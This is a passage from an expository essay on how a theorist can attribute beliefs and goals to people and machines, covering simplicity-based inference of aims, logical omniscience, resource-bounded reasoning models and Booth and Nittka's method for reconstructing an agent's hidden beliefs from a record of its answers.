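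Reversing the agent's aims also adds little complexity to an explanation. A sensible explanation is that the woman wants to stay dry and plans fairly well. If we change the sign of every reward and add an instruction to the planner to change it back, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. But in this version she wants to get wet and reliably does what is worst for her aims. An assistant who relied on simplicity to infer her aims might therefore work towards the opposite of what she wants.

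These results hold for programming languages in which operations like changing a sign are short. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but the only reason to choose it would be to get that answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation would have to specify every human bias, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign-reversal result does not depend on that argument. McCarthy's preference for the account that ascribes fewer beliefs therefore needs his other criteria, such as the requirement that behaviour be somewhat rational given the machine's goals.

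### Beliefs and goals in a single description

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) keep the assumption that the system is rational and ask which beliefs and goals are consistent with its behaviour. Dennett inspired their work, but they do not claim to capture his whole account. They assume the theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including the probability of each response if it responds at random.

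The theorist describes the system's mind with a teleo-environment, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step it also registers success or failure, which the system cannot see. The system's goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. A theorist may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other behaviour would do better in it than the system's own. The environment then represents what the system believes about the world, and the success signal represents what it wants, though neither has to match reality.

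Every system has at least one interpretation on which it is perfectly rational. In an environment where success never depends on what the system does, no behaviour is better than any other, so a thermostat, a stone and a chess champion are all perfectly rational.

McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has a description under which no other behaviour would do as well exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history. Having such a description therefore does not distinguish genuine agents from other deterministic systems. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, so if it is optimal, the policies it mixes are optimal too, and the optimum is not unique. For a deterministic system, the theorist can always construct an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour permanently destroys its chance of success.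 A thermostat could then be described as believing that it must switch the heating on at exactly 19 degrees or lose everything. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attribution fits the behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. Their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which permissible attributions are better than others. Whether this counts against the reality of beliefs is a separate question.

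They think limits on what a system can compute or remember may help. Their formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, he must leave the motorway at the second exit but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. The only best policy for a driver with no memory is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

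Another of their examples shows why beliefs should not be read directly from well-chosen actions. An agent needs only one success and believes there is a 90% chance that it has already had one. If so, it is in environment X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it is in Y, where only action B would succeed. It should choose B, because its action matters only if it is in Y. An observer might conclude that the agent believes it is in Y, when it gives Y only a 10% chance.

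Knowing something about the system's internals would narrow the possibilities. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) require the theorist to match each internal state with probabilistic beliefs, so that the beliefs update by Bayes' theorem when the system changes state. Not every mapping meets this requirement, though consistent beliefs may still be false.

### Assumptions that restore content

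A theorist who cannot look inside a system has to assume something about what it is likely to believe or want. Under the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter makes a speaker's beliefs come out mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Umbrellas do not attract rain, so the woman probably does not think they do, and therefore probably wants to stay dry. Dennett's similar rule is to attribute the relevant truths that the system's experience has made available to it. Charity can be too generous. If a friend has lied to the woman about the forecast, she ought to have a false belief, and an interpreter who maximises agreement may give her a true one. Davidson's defenders can say that charity allows errors the interpreter can explain, but then the interpreter needs to know what has happened to her.

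In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out from them what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life, including its misleading evidence. Lewis's rationalisation principle requires these beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does. Under another principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The other principles mostly concern language.

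A critic could object that rationalisation leaves too little room for weakness of will. If Karl keeps eating cake while insisting that he wants to lose weight, a theorist following the principle will tend to conclude that he doesn't much want to. Lewis later answered that the theory describes typical people, so an individual may depart from it.

Lewis also came to think that fitting the evidence was not enough. According to Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, he argued that radically different systems of belief and desire will always fit everything Karl has sensed and chosen. He therefore ruled out some systems as ineligible, however well they fit. His argument seems to contradict the representation theorems, but Elliott argues that "choice" has a different meaning in each. A theorist who watches the woman reach for the left-hand ticket has seen only an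 arm move. To record a preference for "theatre if it rains", the theorist must already know what she thinks the ticket is for. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the conflict comes from the theorems' unrealistic conditions, since Lewis's argument does not seem to need Karl to break them. Lewis's solution also requires a way to decide which systems are eligible, which is difficult. Human interests are a reasonable guide for Karl, but possibly a poor one for a bat or a machine.

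Experimenters often avoid the problem by fixing the payoffs. Suppose the woman names a probability of rain, *r*, and receives £10 minus a penalty of £10 × (1 − *r*)² if it rains or £10 × *r*² if it doesn't. By her own estimate, her average payment is highest when *r* equals her degree of belief. If that is 0.25, answering 0.25 earns £8.13 on average, and answering 0.5 earns £7.50. But the experimenter controls only the money, so someone who dislikes risk will move her answer towards 0.5, and someone who wants to seem well informed may move it the other way. Similarly, a machine may not pursue the score that its designer offers. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually take the environment as known instead and solve for what the agent wants, so they can mistake a false belief for a strange desire.

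The remaining option is to assume that other people want roughly what we want. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must already do something like this, because they routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, even though behaviour alone could not justify their judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because the assumptions include views about what is reasonable. They also cite evidence that the agreement is limited. In one experiment, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A common simplification in machine learning is that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This fails when the errors are systematic. For example, a woman who forgets her umbrella every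 morning would appear not to mind the rain.

Shared aims can still be useful if the theorist treats them as a range. Suppose that most people in the woman's position would pay between £5 and £10 to avoid a soaking, and that she would pay at most £2 for an umbrella. Her degree of belief in rain is then between 0.2 and 0.4. This range is too wide to show whether she has seen the forecast, but it rules out her being sure of rain.

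## Choosing a finite stock of beliefs and a rule that generates the rest

Once a theorist has some idea of what a system wants, they can start writing down what it believes. They must choose a finite base of beliefs and a rule that generates the rest. The rule is usually the more important choice, because a wrong rule causes the same kind of error throughout the description, while a wrong entry in the base affects only the beliefs that depend on it.

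Suppose Tom tells a theorist that today is Monday (P), that if it is Monday the museum is shut, that if the museum is shut his friend Nadia is at home, and that if Nadia is at home her car is in the drive. When the theorist asks, he agrees that the museum is shut (Q) and that Nadia is at home (R), but says he doesn't know whether her car is in the drive (S). The base is P, P→Q, Q→R and R→S, where the arrow means "if … then". Classical logic counts P→Q as false only when P is true and Q is false. The theorist needs a rule that derives Q and R from this base but not S.

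### Full logical closure

The simplest rule is full logical closure, under which Tom believes everything that follows logically from the base. The standard model, from Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), represents a person's beliefs by the set of situations compatible with them, and the person believes whatever is true in all of those situations. Our four claims can be true or false in 16 combinations. P eliminates the eight in which it is not Monday. P→Q then eliminates four more, Q→R two more, and R→S one more. All four claims are true in the only combination left, so Tom believes that the car is in the drive.

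This rule credits Tom with far more than S. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006), the philosopher Mark Jago lists seven conditions called logical omniscience. The strongest is that people know everything their knowledge entails. It implies that everyone knows every logical truth, including those too long for anyone to read. Belief has the same problem in Hintikka's model, and contradictions make it worse. If the base is contradictory, it eliminates every situation. No situation is then left in which any claim is false, so the person believes everything.

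The logician Gottlob Frege's base of beliefs was contradictory. *Imagine the Possibilities* (Jago 2006) describes how Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was in press, to point out that his system was inconsistent. Frege immediately began to question his principles. Under full closure, he already believed the contradiction and every other claim, so he could not have learned anything from Russell's letter.

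Hintikka was aware of the problem and defended his rules as describing an idealised notion. He argued that if someone could show Tom, by an argument he would accept, that the car must be in the drive, it would be irrational for Tom to keep saying he didn't know. Jago objects that people would not accept every valid argument, because some arguments are too long to follow and some people reject parts of classical logic. Hintikka could reply that any logical proof is enough, whether or not Tom would accept it, but then his defence would only restate the undisputed point that S follows from the base.

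Full closure is more convincing as an account of what Tom is committed to. Jago (*Belief and Bounded Rationality*, unpublished manuscript) treats people's commitments as an upper limit on what they believe and their judgements as a lower limit. He would work out the commitments in a logic where a contradiction does not entail everything, so Frege is not committed to every claim. On this account, Tom believes at least the four claims in the base, plus Q and R, and at most everything they commit him to. Smithies (*Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, 2015) goes further, arguing that rationality requires logical omniscience. That could be true of an ideal reasoner even if Tom does not know where the car is.

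### Weakening the logic or filtering its results

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), the computer scientist Hector Levesque kept full closure for what he called implicit belief and defined a narrower notion, explicit belief. He replaced Hintikka's possible situations with situations in which a claim can be true, false, both or neither. Tom explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation his explicit beliefs leave open. A conditional such as R→S is true in a situation if R is false or S is true there.

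This change blocks S, but it also blocks Q and R. The whole base is true in a situation where P is both true and false, while Q and R are only false. P→Q is true there because P is false, and the other two conditionals are true because Q and R are false. Since Q and R are not true in that situation, Tom explicitly believes neither. The theorist can add Q and R to the base by hand, and S still does not follow, because R could be both true and false in a situation where S is neither. Levesque's logic can therefore describe Tom's answers, but it does not explain why he stopped at R.

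Jago argues that weakening the logic misidentifies the problem. People miss consequences because they have limited time, memory and attention, not because they lack basic principles of reasoning. In a weaker logic, Tom still reasons perfectly, only with fewer principles, and he still believes "it is Monday or X" for every X, however long. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, similarly complain that some theories of degrees of belief replace logical omniscience with a different logical idealisation. It is also odd to suppose that Tom leaves open a situation in which Nadia both is and isn't at home. A defender of Levesque could reply that the situations are only a formal device and need not be possibilities that Tom would take seriously.

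Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a filter in *Belief, Awareness and Limited Reasoning* (1988). Tom implicitly believes everything that follows from his beliefs, but explicitly believes only the implicit beliefs in his awareness set, a list of the sentences he is aware of. If Q and R are on the list and S is not, the filter gives the right result.

"Awareness" cannot have its ordinary meaning here, though, because Tom has just mentioned Nadia's car in stating R→S and so is aware of the subject. Fagin and Halpern allow other readings, including one on which the set contains whatever the system can work out in a given time. They also allow the set to be very irregular, because a program that can derive "A and B" in a given time may be unable to derive "B and A" in that time. Jago asks why, if some principle determines which sentences are in the set, the theorist doesn't use it to define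 belief directly. Without such a principle, the set is just a list of Tom's answers and cannot help predict the next one.

### Limiting the rules or the number of steps

Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986) defines a believer by a base set of beliefs and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete. The believer believes everything the rules can derive from the base, however many steps it takes. Tom's example needs only modus ponens, which lets him infer B from A and A→B. He believes Q, R and S if he has this rule, and none of them if he lacks it. The theorist could invent a version of modus ponens that does not apply to cars, but would need independent reason to think Tom reasons that way.

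Konolige's model is better suited to a system that never makes a certain kind of inference. Suppose Tom believes that if Nadia is out, the museum is open (Q→R), but when he learns that she is out, he never concludes that the museum is open. If he fails in the same way with every conditional, however short the argument and however much time he has, it is reasonable to leave that kind of inference out of the rules attributed to him.

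The remaining option is to limit how many times he can apply them. In *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, Jago represents reasoning as a series of belief states. The first contains the initial stock, and each use of modus ponens produces a new state with exactly one more belief. The reasoner never revises or forgets a belief, and the theorist needs further rules for absorbing new information. Tom reaches Q in one step, R in two and S in three, so a limit of two steps gives exactly the beliefs he expressed. The limit also explains his uncertainty about S. In *Imagine the Possibilities*, a claim remains possible for a reasoner who cannot derive a contradiction from it within the limit, and Tom would need three steps to rule out "the car is not in the drive".

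Limiting the number of steps does not necessarily limit the number of beliefs. The rule for the beers in the fridge generates an infinite series of beliefs, each one step from the base.

When several inferences are available, the theorist must also decide whether to credit a system with everything it could derive or only with what it is sure to derive. In Jago's example, a shop's program has rules that anyone who spends more than 1,000 is a premium customer and that premium customers get 10% off every product. It initially believes that Jones has spent that much and that the shop sells iBooks and sunglasses. It must first infer that Jones is a premium customer, but it could then infer his discount on either product. It can therefore derive the iBook discount in two steps, but is certain to have done so only after three. Someone who knew its rules and initial beliefs would still not know everything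 it believed after two steps.

The theorist's own resources are limited too. In *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, Alechina and Logan (2010) study reasoners with limited memory and computing power who attribute beliefs and inference rules to one another. They show that these attributions are not guaranteed to be correct, even in the limit. They propose attributing reasoning strategies as well, which in the shop would mean knowing which product the program considers first.

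### How long is a step?

The number of steps in an argument depends on which inferences the theorist counts as single steps. *Imagine the Possibilities* describes a reasoner who knows that at least one of several claims is true and that all but the last are false. With three claims, this is like knowing that the culprit is Ann, Ben or Cal, and that it is neither Ann nor Ben. Under the paper's rules, the reasoner needs two steps to separate "not Ann" from "not Ben" and two more to eliminate Ann and then Ben, so identifying Cal takes four. Most people would identify Cal at once, but a theorist who limited Tom to two steps under these rules would predict that he couldn't. If he could, the theorist would do better to count the whole elimination as one step, or give each kind of inference its own weight.

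The count of steps also needs a starting point. Tom has just affirmed R. If the theorist adds R to Tom's base and allows him two more steps, Tom can reach S in one, and the rule wrongly predicts that he will affirm S. The limit therefore has to apply to something definite, such as the reasoning Tom can do in one conversation.

Tom's failure is strange because he affirms both R and R→S. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, argues that everyone must fail in this way somewhere. Any logical consequence can be reached by a chain of trivial inferences, so anyone who doesn't know all the consequences of what she knows must miss a trivial one. But if we say which one she misses, we seem to make her irrational. Jago compares this to greed. Taking three sweets at a party isn't greedy and taking a thousand is, but nobody can say which sweet makes the difference. He concludes that a rational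 person never definitely fails to know a trivial consequence of what she definitely knows.

Jago says that almost all of this applies to belief as well. If so, a theorist who says Tom's limit is exactly two steps is being too precise, and Tom's plain "I don't know" needs more explanation. He may not have been paying attention, or he may have been less sure of R than he sounded. If a designer has set a program to stop after two inferences, though, the exact limit is a fact about the code.

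### Premises that never come together

Tom might have enough time to draw the conclusion but fail to bring its premises together. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He attributed this inconsistency to his beliefs being in separate fragments, which he used in different situations. Similarly, Tom might use one fragment, containing P, P→Q and Q→R, to think about people's whereabouts and another, containing R→S, to think about parking. He would then believe Q and R but not S, even with full closure inside each fragment.

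Jago accepts that people often have fragmented beliefs, but denies that fragmentation explains every consequence they miss. Someone attempting a difficult proof may have written all the premises on one page and still not believe most of what follows from them. According to the fragment theory, she believes all their consequences once she joins the premises with "and", even though that is the easy part of the proof. One reply is that a mathematician who doesn't know a theorem lacks information about what its sentences mean. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that combining this reply with fragmentation still does not make Hintikka's kind of model fit ordinary people.

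### Revising downwards or building upwards

In *True Believers*, Dennett advises the theorist to start by assuming that people believe all the implications of their beliefs and no contradictory pairs, and then to revise downwards as circumstances require. The theorist needs to assume only that a system is rational enough to reach the implications that matter to its present situation.

In Tom's case, the theorist begins by crediting him with S and removes it when he says he doesn't know. But full closure also includes "Nadia is at home and her car is in the drive" and "if it is Monday, her car is in the drive". The theorist should obviously remove the first as well. The second is less clear, since Tom might agree to it if asked, and Dennett's advice gives no way to decide.

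In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago looks for a principled way to revise downwards and finds none. He considers a measure of logical competence, based on Hintikka's later work, that depends on how many quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") a sentence nests inside one another. "Everyone has a friend" has a depth of two. People of a given competence recognise every logical truth up to a certain depth and may make mistakes beyond it. This doesn't help with Tom, because his sentences, as the letters represent them, contain no quantifiers. He therefore believes S at every level of competence.

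Another measure counts the inferences in the shortest derivation of each belief and discards the beliefs with the longest derivations first. This works for Tom, because S takes three inferences and R only two. Jago objects that people do not reason equally well about everything. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may have beliefs about it that rest on very long arguments, but miss much shorter arguments in another field. A logician may even prove a difficult theorem and then have trouble with a corollary.

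His other objection is that the same beliefs can be derived in different ways. Suppose the theorist can explain what Tom does only by crediting him with P, Q and P→Q. Tom may have started with P and P→Q and inferred Q in one step. Or he may have seen a "closed" sign, started with P and Q, and inferred P→Q. That inference takes two steps in classical logic, from Q to "not-P or Q" and then to P→Q. The theorist cannot tell which happened, so cannot say how much reasoning Tom did or how far to revise the assumption that he is perfectly rational.

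Jago prefers to characterise beliefs directly, as roughly what a reasoner can derive within a limit on time or memory. The theorist starts with a small base of beliefs and adds to it, as in the step-by-step models in Jago's published papers. Solaki (2019), in *Rule-based Reasoners in Epistemic Logic*, also tracks individual inferences, to describe reasoners who are logically competent but not omniscient.

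Building upwards seems better to me than revising downwards, but only slightly.

Building upwards avoids the problem of multiple derivations because the theorist has to choose a base at the outset. But someone who revised downwards could choose the same base, count inferences from it in the same way, and end up with the same beliefs. In either case, the theorist needs evidence about whether Tom saw the sign. Uneven competence is also a problem for any single limit on steps, so a theorist who builds upwards may need different limits for different subjects.

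Dennett could also reply that everyday predictions seldom need an exact measure of rationality. We can predict that Tom will look for Nadia at her house without deciding how many inferences he can make. The measure matters more when the question is about reasoning. Jago points out that if we assume a student is perfectly rational and wants to give true answers in a first-year logic exam, we should expect him to score close to 100%, but few students do.

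### Which derived claims are beliefs?

A rule can fit all of Tom's answers and still generate claims that he didn't believe until someone asked. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago suggests that a sincere and attentive person's assent when asked is a good but fallible test for an implicit belief. The test can go wrong because the question itself may prompt the person to form the belief. In *Tacit Belief* (1986), William Lycan discussed the difficulties of defining tacit belief by what someone would readily assent to or could quickly derive from stored beliefs.

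Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes standing beliefs, which a person only has to retrieve, from dispositions to form new ones. Someone who can multiply 17 by 23 but never has is only disposed to believe that the answer is 391. Tom believed that Nadia was at home before the theorist asked if he had already worked it out, but he was only disposed to believe it if he worked it out in order to answer. On this view, many supposed tacit beliefs, perhaps including the one about zebras and overcoats, are only dispositions to believe.

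Mark Crimmins takes a more generous view in *Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs* (1992), where he holds that people tacitly believe something if it is as if they explicitly believed it. The zebra belief seems to qualify, because of the astonishment Dennett described. The multiplication does not, because the same woman might pay without noticing the mistake if a shop charged her £381 for 17 items at £23 each.

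Crimmins's approach is easier for an outside observer to apply, because Audi's distinction depends on whether the system retrieved an answer or worked it out. A slow answer suggests that the system worked it out, but some memories are slow to retrieve. The difficulty with Crimmins's approach is deciding how close the resemblance must be. Tom might go to Nadia's house to find her, as if he had R stored, but take longer to say where she is than someone who had just seen her there.

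*Belief and Bounded Rationality* adopts the principle that we should not credit people with beliefs they could not assent to, given their cognitive limitations. This rules out belief in theorems that nobody could prove or follow. But it also rules out every belief of McCarthy's thermostat, which cannot assent to anything, and possibly the unconscious beliefs that a person would sincerely deny. For systems like these, the theorist could ask instead whether the system could act on the belief.

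### Choosing a rule for a particular system

The way a system fails is the best guide to which rule to choose. If it misses more consequences as arguments get longer, and fewer when it has more time, a limit on the number of steps is a natural choice. A weak chess player, for example, may know all the rules and still think a bad move is good because she cannot look far enough ahead to see what is wrong with it. If extra time makes no difference and the system misses the same kind of inference in short arguments as in long ones, it probably lacks an inference rule, as in Konolige's model. If it draws the conclusion as soon as someone puts the premises side by side, its beliefs are probably in separate fragments.

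Levesque's logic may suit a database that collects reports from several sources. Two reports may contradict each other about whether a shipment has arrived, and nobody would want to conclude from this that the database believes everything. An awareness set is useful when the theorist knows independently which subjects a system can represent. A program with no vocabulary for cars cannot have a belief about Nadia's car, whatever follows from its data.

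Full closure is appropriate when the theorist wants to know what follows from the information a system has, whether or not the system has worked it out. Logicians often use it this way to analyse networks of computers. It may also be accurate for a program that works with a few claims and checks every combination of them. Four claims have 16 combinations, but 40 have about a trillion, so a rule that describes the small program correctly may fail for a larger one built the same way.

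When more than one rule fits the answers so far, the theorist should consider how much each one predicts about new cases. A limit of two steps is a single number, and it predicts what Tom will say about any similar chain of conditionals. An awareness set that only leaves out S fits his answers equally well, but it predicts nothing about the next chain until the theorist adds more sentences to the list.

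## Reconstructing hidden beliefs from a record of answers

Tom stated the four claims in his belief base himself, so the theorist only had to choose a rule. More often the theorist also has to work out the base from how the system responds to new information. Booth and Nittka give a method for this in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* (2008). The theorist knows what the system heard and some of what it then believed or did not believe, and works back to what it believed before the record began. An earlier version, *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (2005), mentions legal cases as a possible use, since guilt often depends on who knew what and when.

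Booth and Nittka's main example uses only letters, but it fits the following story. While Ruth is travelling, a friend phones to read her notes from the neighbours. The friend first reads a note that the lights are on in Mrs Hill's house, and Ruth says somebody must be at home. The friend then reads one that Mrs Hill is in Spain, and Ruth says she is no longer sure anybody is at home. The last note is that Mrs Hill is at the village shop, and Ruth says this means Mrs Hill isn't in Spain.

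Let L stand for "the lights are on", H for "somebody is at home", S for "Mrs Hill is in Spain" and V for "Mrs Hill is at the village shop".

### The assumed state

The theorist cannot see how Ruth forms her beliefs and so assumes a simple procedure. Her state consists of a sequence of sentences and a core belief, which she keeps even when new information contradicts it. When she hears something, she adds it to the end of the sequence and leaves the core belief unchanged.

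To find out what she believes, the theorist starts with the core and goes backwards through the sequence, from the newest sentence to the oldest. The theorist adds each sentence that is consistent with everything collected so far and skips any that is not. Booth and Nittka write this as a function *f*, which turns a sequence of sentences into a single sentence:

- *f*(*a*₁) = *a*₁.
- *f*(*a*ₘ, …, *a*₁) = "*a*ₘ and *f*(*a*ₘ₋₁, …, *a*₁)", if that is consistent.
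- Otherwise, *f*(*a*ₘ, …, *a*₁) = *f*(*a*ₘ₋₁, …, *a*₁).

The core takes the place of *a*₁, and the most recent news comes next. Ruth believes the resulting sentence and, under full logical closure, everything that follows from it. Full closure is unrealistic, but assuming it does little harm with four short sentences.

Under this procedure, Ruth believes any news consistent with her core. News that contradicts the core leaves her beliefs unchanged. She also trusts recent news over older news, an assumption that Nittka and Booth (2008), in *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, admit is highly debatable. They also assume that she is sincere and that the facts do not change while she hears about them.

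### What counts as an explanation

Each entry in the record has three parts: what the system heard, something it then believed, and a finite set of sentences it did not then believe. Ruth's record has three entries:

1. She heard L and believed H.
2. She heard S and did not believe H.
3. She heard V and believed not-S.

The theorist can leave a part blank if they have no information about it. The record may omit any number of Ruth's beliefs, but for now it must include everything she heard.

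A starting state explains the record if its core is consistent and if adding the messages one at a time produces every recorded belief and none of the recorded non-beliefs. With an inconsistent core, Ruth would believe everything. The 2005 version allowed an inconsistent core as a last resort, but Booth and Nittka later decided it was better to admit that they had no explanation.

If one state explains a record, infinitely many do. Booth and Nittka look for the one that attributes the least to the system. They find the best sequence for a given core, and then the weakest core that can explain the record.

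### Translating the record into conditional beliefs

The record describes Ruth at three different times, but the theorist wants to know about her state before any of them. Several messages in a row have the same effect on her beliefs as one combined message, which the theorist finds by applying the function *f* to the messages and the core. The theorist can therefore use each entry to identify a conditional belief that Ruth had, or lacked, at the start.

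Suppose first that her core is empty. The three messages are logically compatible, so the combined message is simply all of them joined by "and". The record becomes:

- On hearing "L", she would believe H.
- On hearing "L and S", she would not believe H.
- On hearing "L, S and V", she would believe not-S.

Ruth could not satisfy the last of these. With an empty core she has no reason to reject any of the three messages, so she would believe them all, including S, and could not consistently believe not-S as well. The theorist has not yet credited her with knowing that nobody can be in Spain and at the village shop at once, and without that belief she has no reason to see S and V as conflicting.

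### Rational closure

The empty core's failure is easy to see here, but a longer record needs a mechanical test. Booth and Nittka adapt one from *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, in which Lehmann and Magidor studied rules with exceptions, such as "birds normally fly". They asked which further rules someone should accept on the basis of a given set. Their answer, rational closure, treats every situation as if it were as plausible as the given rules allow. They did not claim that it suits every purpose, and *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) calls it the basic form of entailment for such rules but not the only acceptable one.

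The version that Booth and Nittka use also handles beliefs that the system would not form. It sorts the conditional beliefs into layers:

1. Turn each "on hearing A, she would believe B" into the plain sentence "if A, then B", and put all these sentences in the first layer.
2. If the layer together with A would yield a belief that she would not form on hearing A, add "not A" to the layer.
3. Move any conditional belief that the layer cannot handle, because the layer rules out its condition, to a new layer. Repeat the process with only those.
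4. Stop when a layer passes on everything it received.

The layers become Ruth's starting sequence, with the first layer at the end, where *f* reaches it before the other layers. If her news contradicts the first layer, *f* skips it and moves to the next layer. Booth and Nittka prove that a consistent core can explain the record exactly when the final layer is trivially true.

With an empty core, the first layer contains "if L, then H" and "if L, S and V, then not-S". L and S together would yield H, which Ruth did not believe after hearing both, so the theorist adds "not both L and S". The layer now rules out two of the conditions, "L and S" and "L, S and V", so both move up to the next layer, where L and S no longer yield H. But "if L, S and V, then not-S" is equivalent to "L, S and V are not all true", so it rules out its own condition in every layer. Since it remains at the end and is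 not trivially true, no starting sequence works with an empty core.

### Strengthening the core

The algorithm adds the leftover sentence to the core and starts again. Ruth's core is now "L, S and V are not all true", which still does not explain her answers. After the last message, *f* starts with this core, adds V, then S, and has to skip L. Ruth would believe that Mrs Hill is both in Spain and at the shop, and conclude that the lights are off.

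This time the leftover sentence is "if the lights are off, S and V are not both true". Together with the existing core, it implies that S and V are not both true, whether the lights are on or off. With that as the core, *f* adds V after the last message, skips S and keeps L, so Ruth believes that Mrs Hill is not in Spain. The final layer is now trivially true and the algorithm stops.

Booth and Nittka call the result the rational explanation. In Ruth's case it contains two beliefs that she did not state. The core is "Mrs Hill is not both in Spain and at the village shop", and the other belief is "if the lights are on, somebody is at home and Mrs Hill is not in Spain".

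If any core can explain a record, the algorithm always finds the weakest one, which is entailed by every other core that explains the record. Only one core is weakest because, if two cores each explain the record, the claim that at least one of them is true also explains it. The search can be slow, since the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of messages.

### Earlier beliefs and a prediction

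The theorist can now run the messages forwards from the reconstructed state. Ruth has the core belief throughout.

| Ruth has just heard | In the record | Reconstructed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No entry | If L, then H and not-S |
| The lights are on | Believes H | L, H, not-S |
| Mrs Hill is in Spain | Does not believe H | L, S, not-V |
| Mrs Hill is at the shop | Believes not-S | L, V, H, not-S |

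Ruth's change of mind is a reason to credit her with believing, before anyone mentioned Spain, that Mrs Hill would not be there if the lights were on. "If the lights are on, somebody is at home" would explain her first answer, but it is consistent with Mrs Hill being in Spain. If that were all she believed, Ruth would have accepted the news about Spain and gone on believing that somebody was at home. She stopped believing it, so the news must have contradicted something she believed.

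At the end, the method also attributes to her a belief she did not express. Once she decides that Mrs Hill is not in Spain, she no longer has a reason to doubt that somebody is at home, so she believes it again.

Suppose the friend now reads out a correction saying that the woman at the shop was not Mrs Hill. Starting from the core, *f* adds not-V, skips V, and then adds the message about Spain, which no longer conflicts with anything. Ruth had skipped that message earlier but not deleted it. The theorist predicts that she will again believe that Mrs Hill is in Spain and be unsure whether anybody is at home.

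### A record that no state explains

Suppose instead that the friend's only message is that Mrs Hill is in Spain, and Ruth replies that she has no idea whether that is true. People often respond like this, but no starting state explains it. Ruth must believe the message if it is consistent with her core, and its negation if it isn't. Supposing that she heard something else before answering doesn't help, because in this framework a system that has heard a claim always believes either that claim or its negation from then on.

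The theorist has to solve this problem by changing the assumptions about how Ruth handles news, because no change to the belief base can solve it. For example, the theorist could assume that she can suspend judgement about claims from a source she does not trust. In *Beyond the Rational Explanation* (2005), Booth and Nittka call their own framework "only partially satisfactory" for records that include non-beliefs.

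The theorist could also describe the message differently. If Ruth heard "a neighbour thinks that Mrs Hill is in Spain", she can believe that without having a view on whether Mrs Hill is in Spain. This may well be the right description, but a theorist who changes the wording whenever an answer doesn't fit will never find out that the framework is wrong.

Some records have no explanation because the behaviour is strange. If a system believes not-p after hearing p, its core must rule out p. If it then believes p after hearing not-p, its core must also rule out not-p, which makes the core inconsistent. Booth and Nittka do not count it as a failure of their method that it cannot explain someone who always believes the opposite of what she hears.

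Another framework may explain a record that Booth and Nittka's cannot. In a version of an example from Liberatore's *Revision by History* (2015), a man believes that the museum is open. He hears that it is raining and that the buses are on strike, and believes both. He then hears that the museum is closed, and afterwards believes only that, with no opinion about the rain or the buses. Booth and Nittka's framework requires him to keep believing that it is raining, since nothing has contradicted it. Natural revision, which changes the order of plausibility among situations as little as possible, can produce exactly these beliefs from some starting state. Liberatore imagines a student who works out from a database's logs that its maintainers had been following natural revision without realising it. A theorist could similarly use a long enough record to compare frameworks, although Liberatore's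 method needs a full statement of the beliefs after each message.

### Messages the theorist missed or did not understand

Nittka and Booth extend the method to records with gaps. Suppose that Ruth responds to the news about the lights in Welsh, which the theorist does not speak, and then takes back what she said when she hears that Mrs Hill is in Spain. The theorist can still conclude that Ruth had believed Mrs Hill was not in Spain, because otherwise hearing that she was there would not have made Ruth give up any of her beliefs.

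The theorist can reach such conclusions mechanically by replacing each unknown sentence with a new letter, using the same letter wherever the sentence recurs, and running the algorithm as before. The theorist then discards any conclusion that mentions the new letters. If the algorithm finds no explanation, none exists, whatever the unknown sentences mean. If it finds one, the part of the core without the new letters belongs to Ruth's core however those letters are interpreted.

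Missing a message altogether is worse. Suppose Ruth hears that the lights are on and says that somebody is at home. She then hears again that the lights are on and says that nobody is. If those were the only messages, no state explains her answers, because hearing the same thing twice in a row changes nothing in this framework. Her answers are easy to explain if someone told her in between that the lights are on a timer and that the house is empty.

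A missed message can also make a core belief unnecessary. In the original story, the theorist credited Ruth with a core belief because nothing else could explain why she rejected the news about Spain. If a neighbour had texted her just before the last message to say that Mrs Hill had cancelled her trip, that text would explain the rejection, and her core could be empty. A theorist who does not know how many messages are missing need only insert one unknown message between each pair of entries. Anything that remains in the core is then safe to attribute to the system, but in Ruth's case nothing remains.

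### Which conclusions are safe

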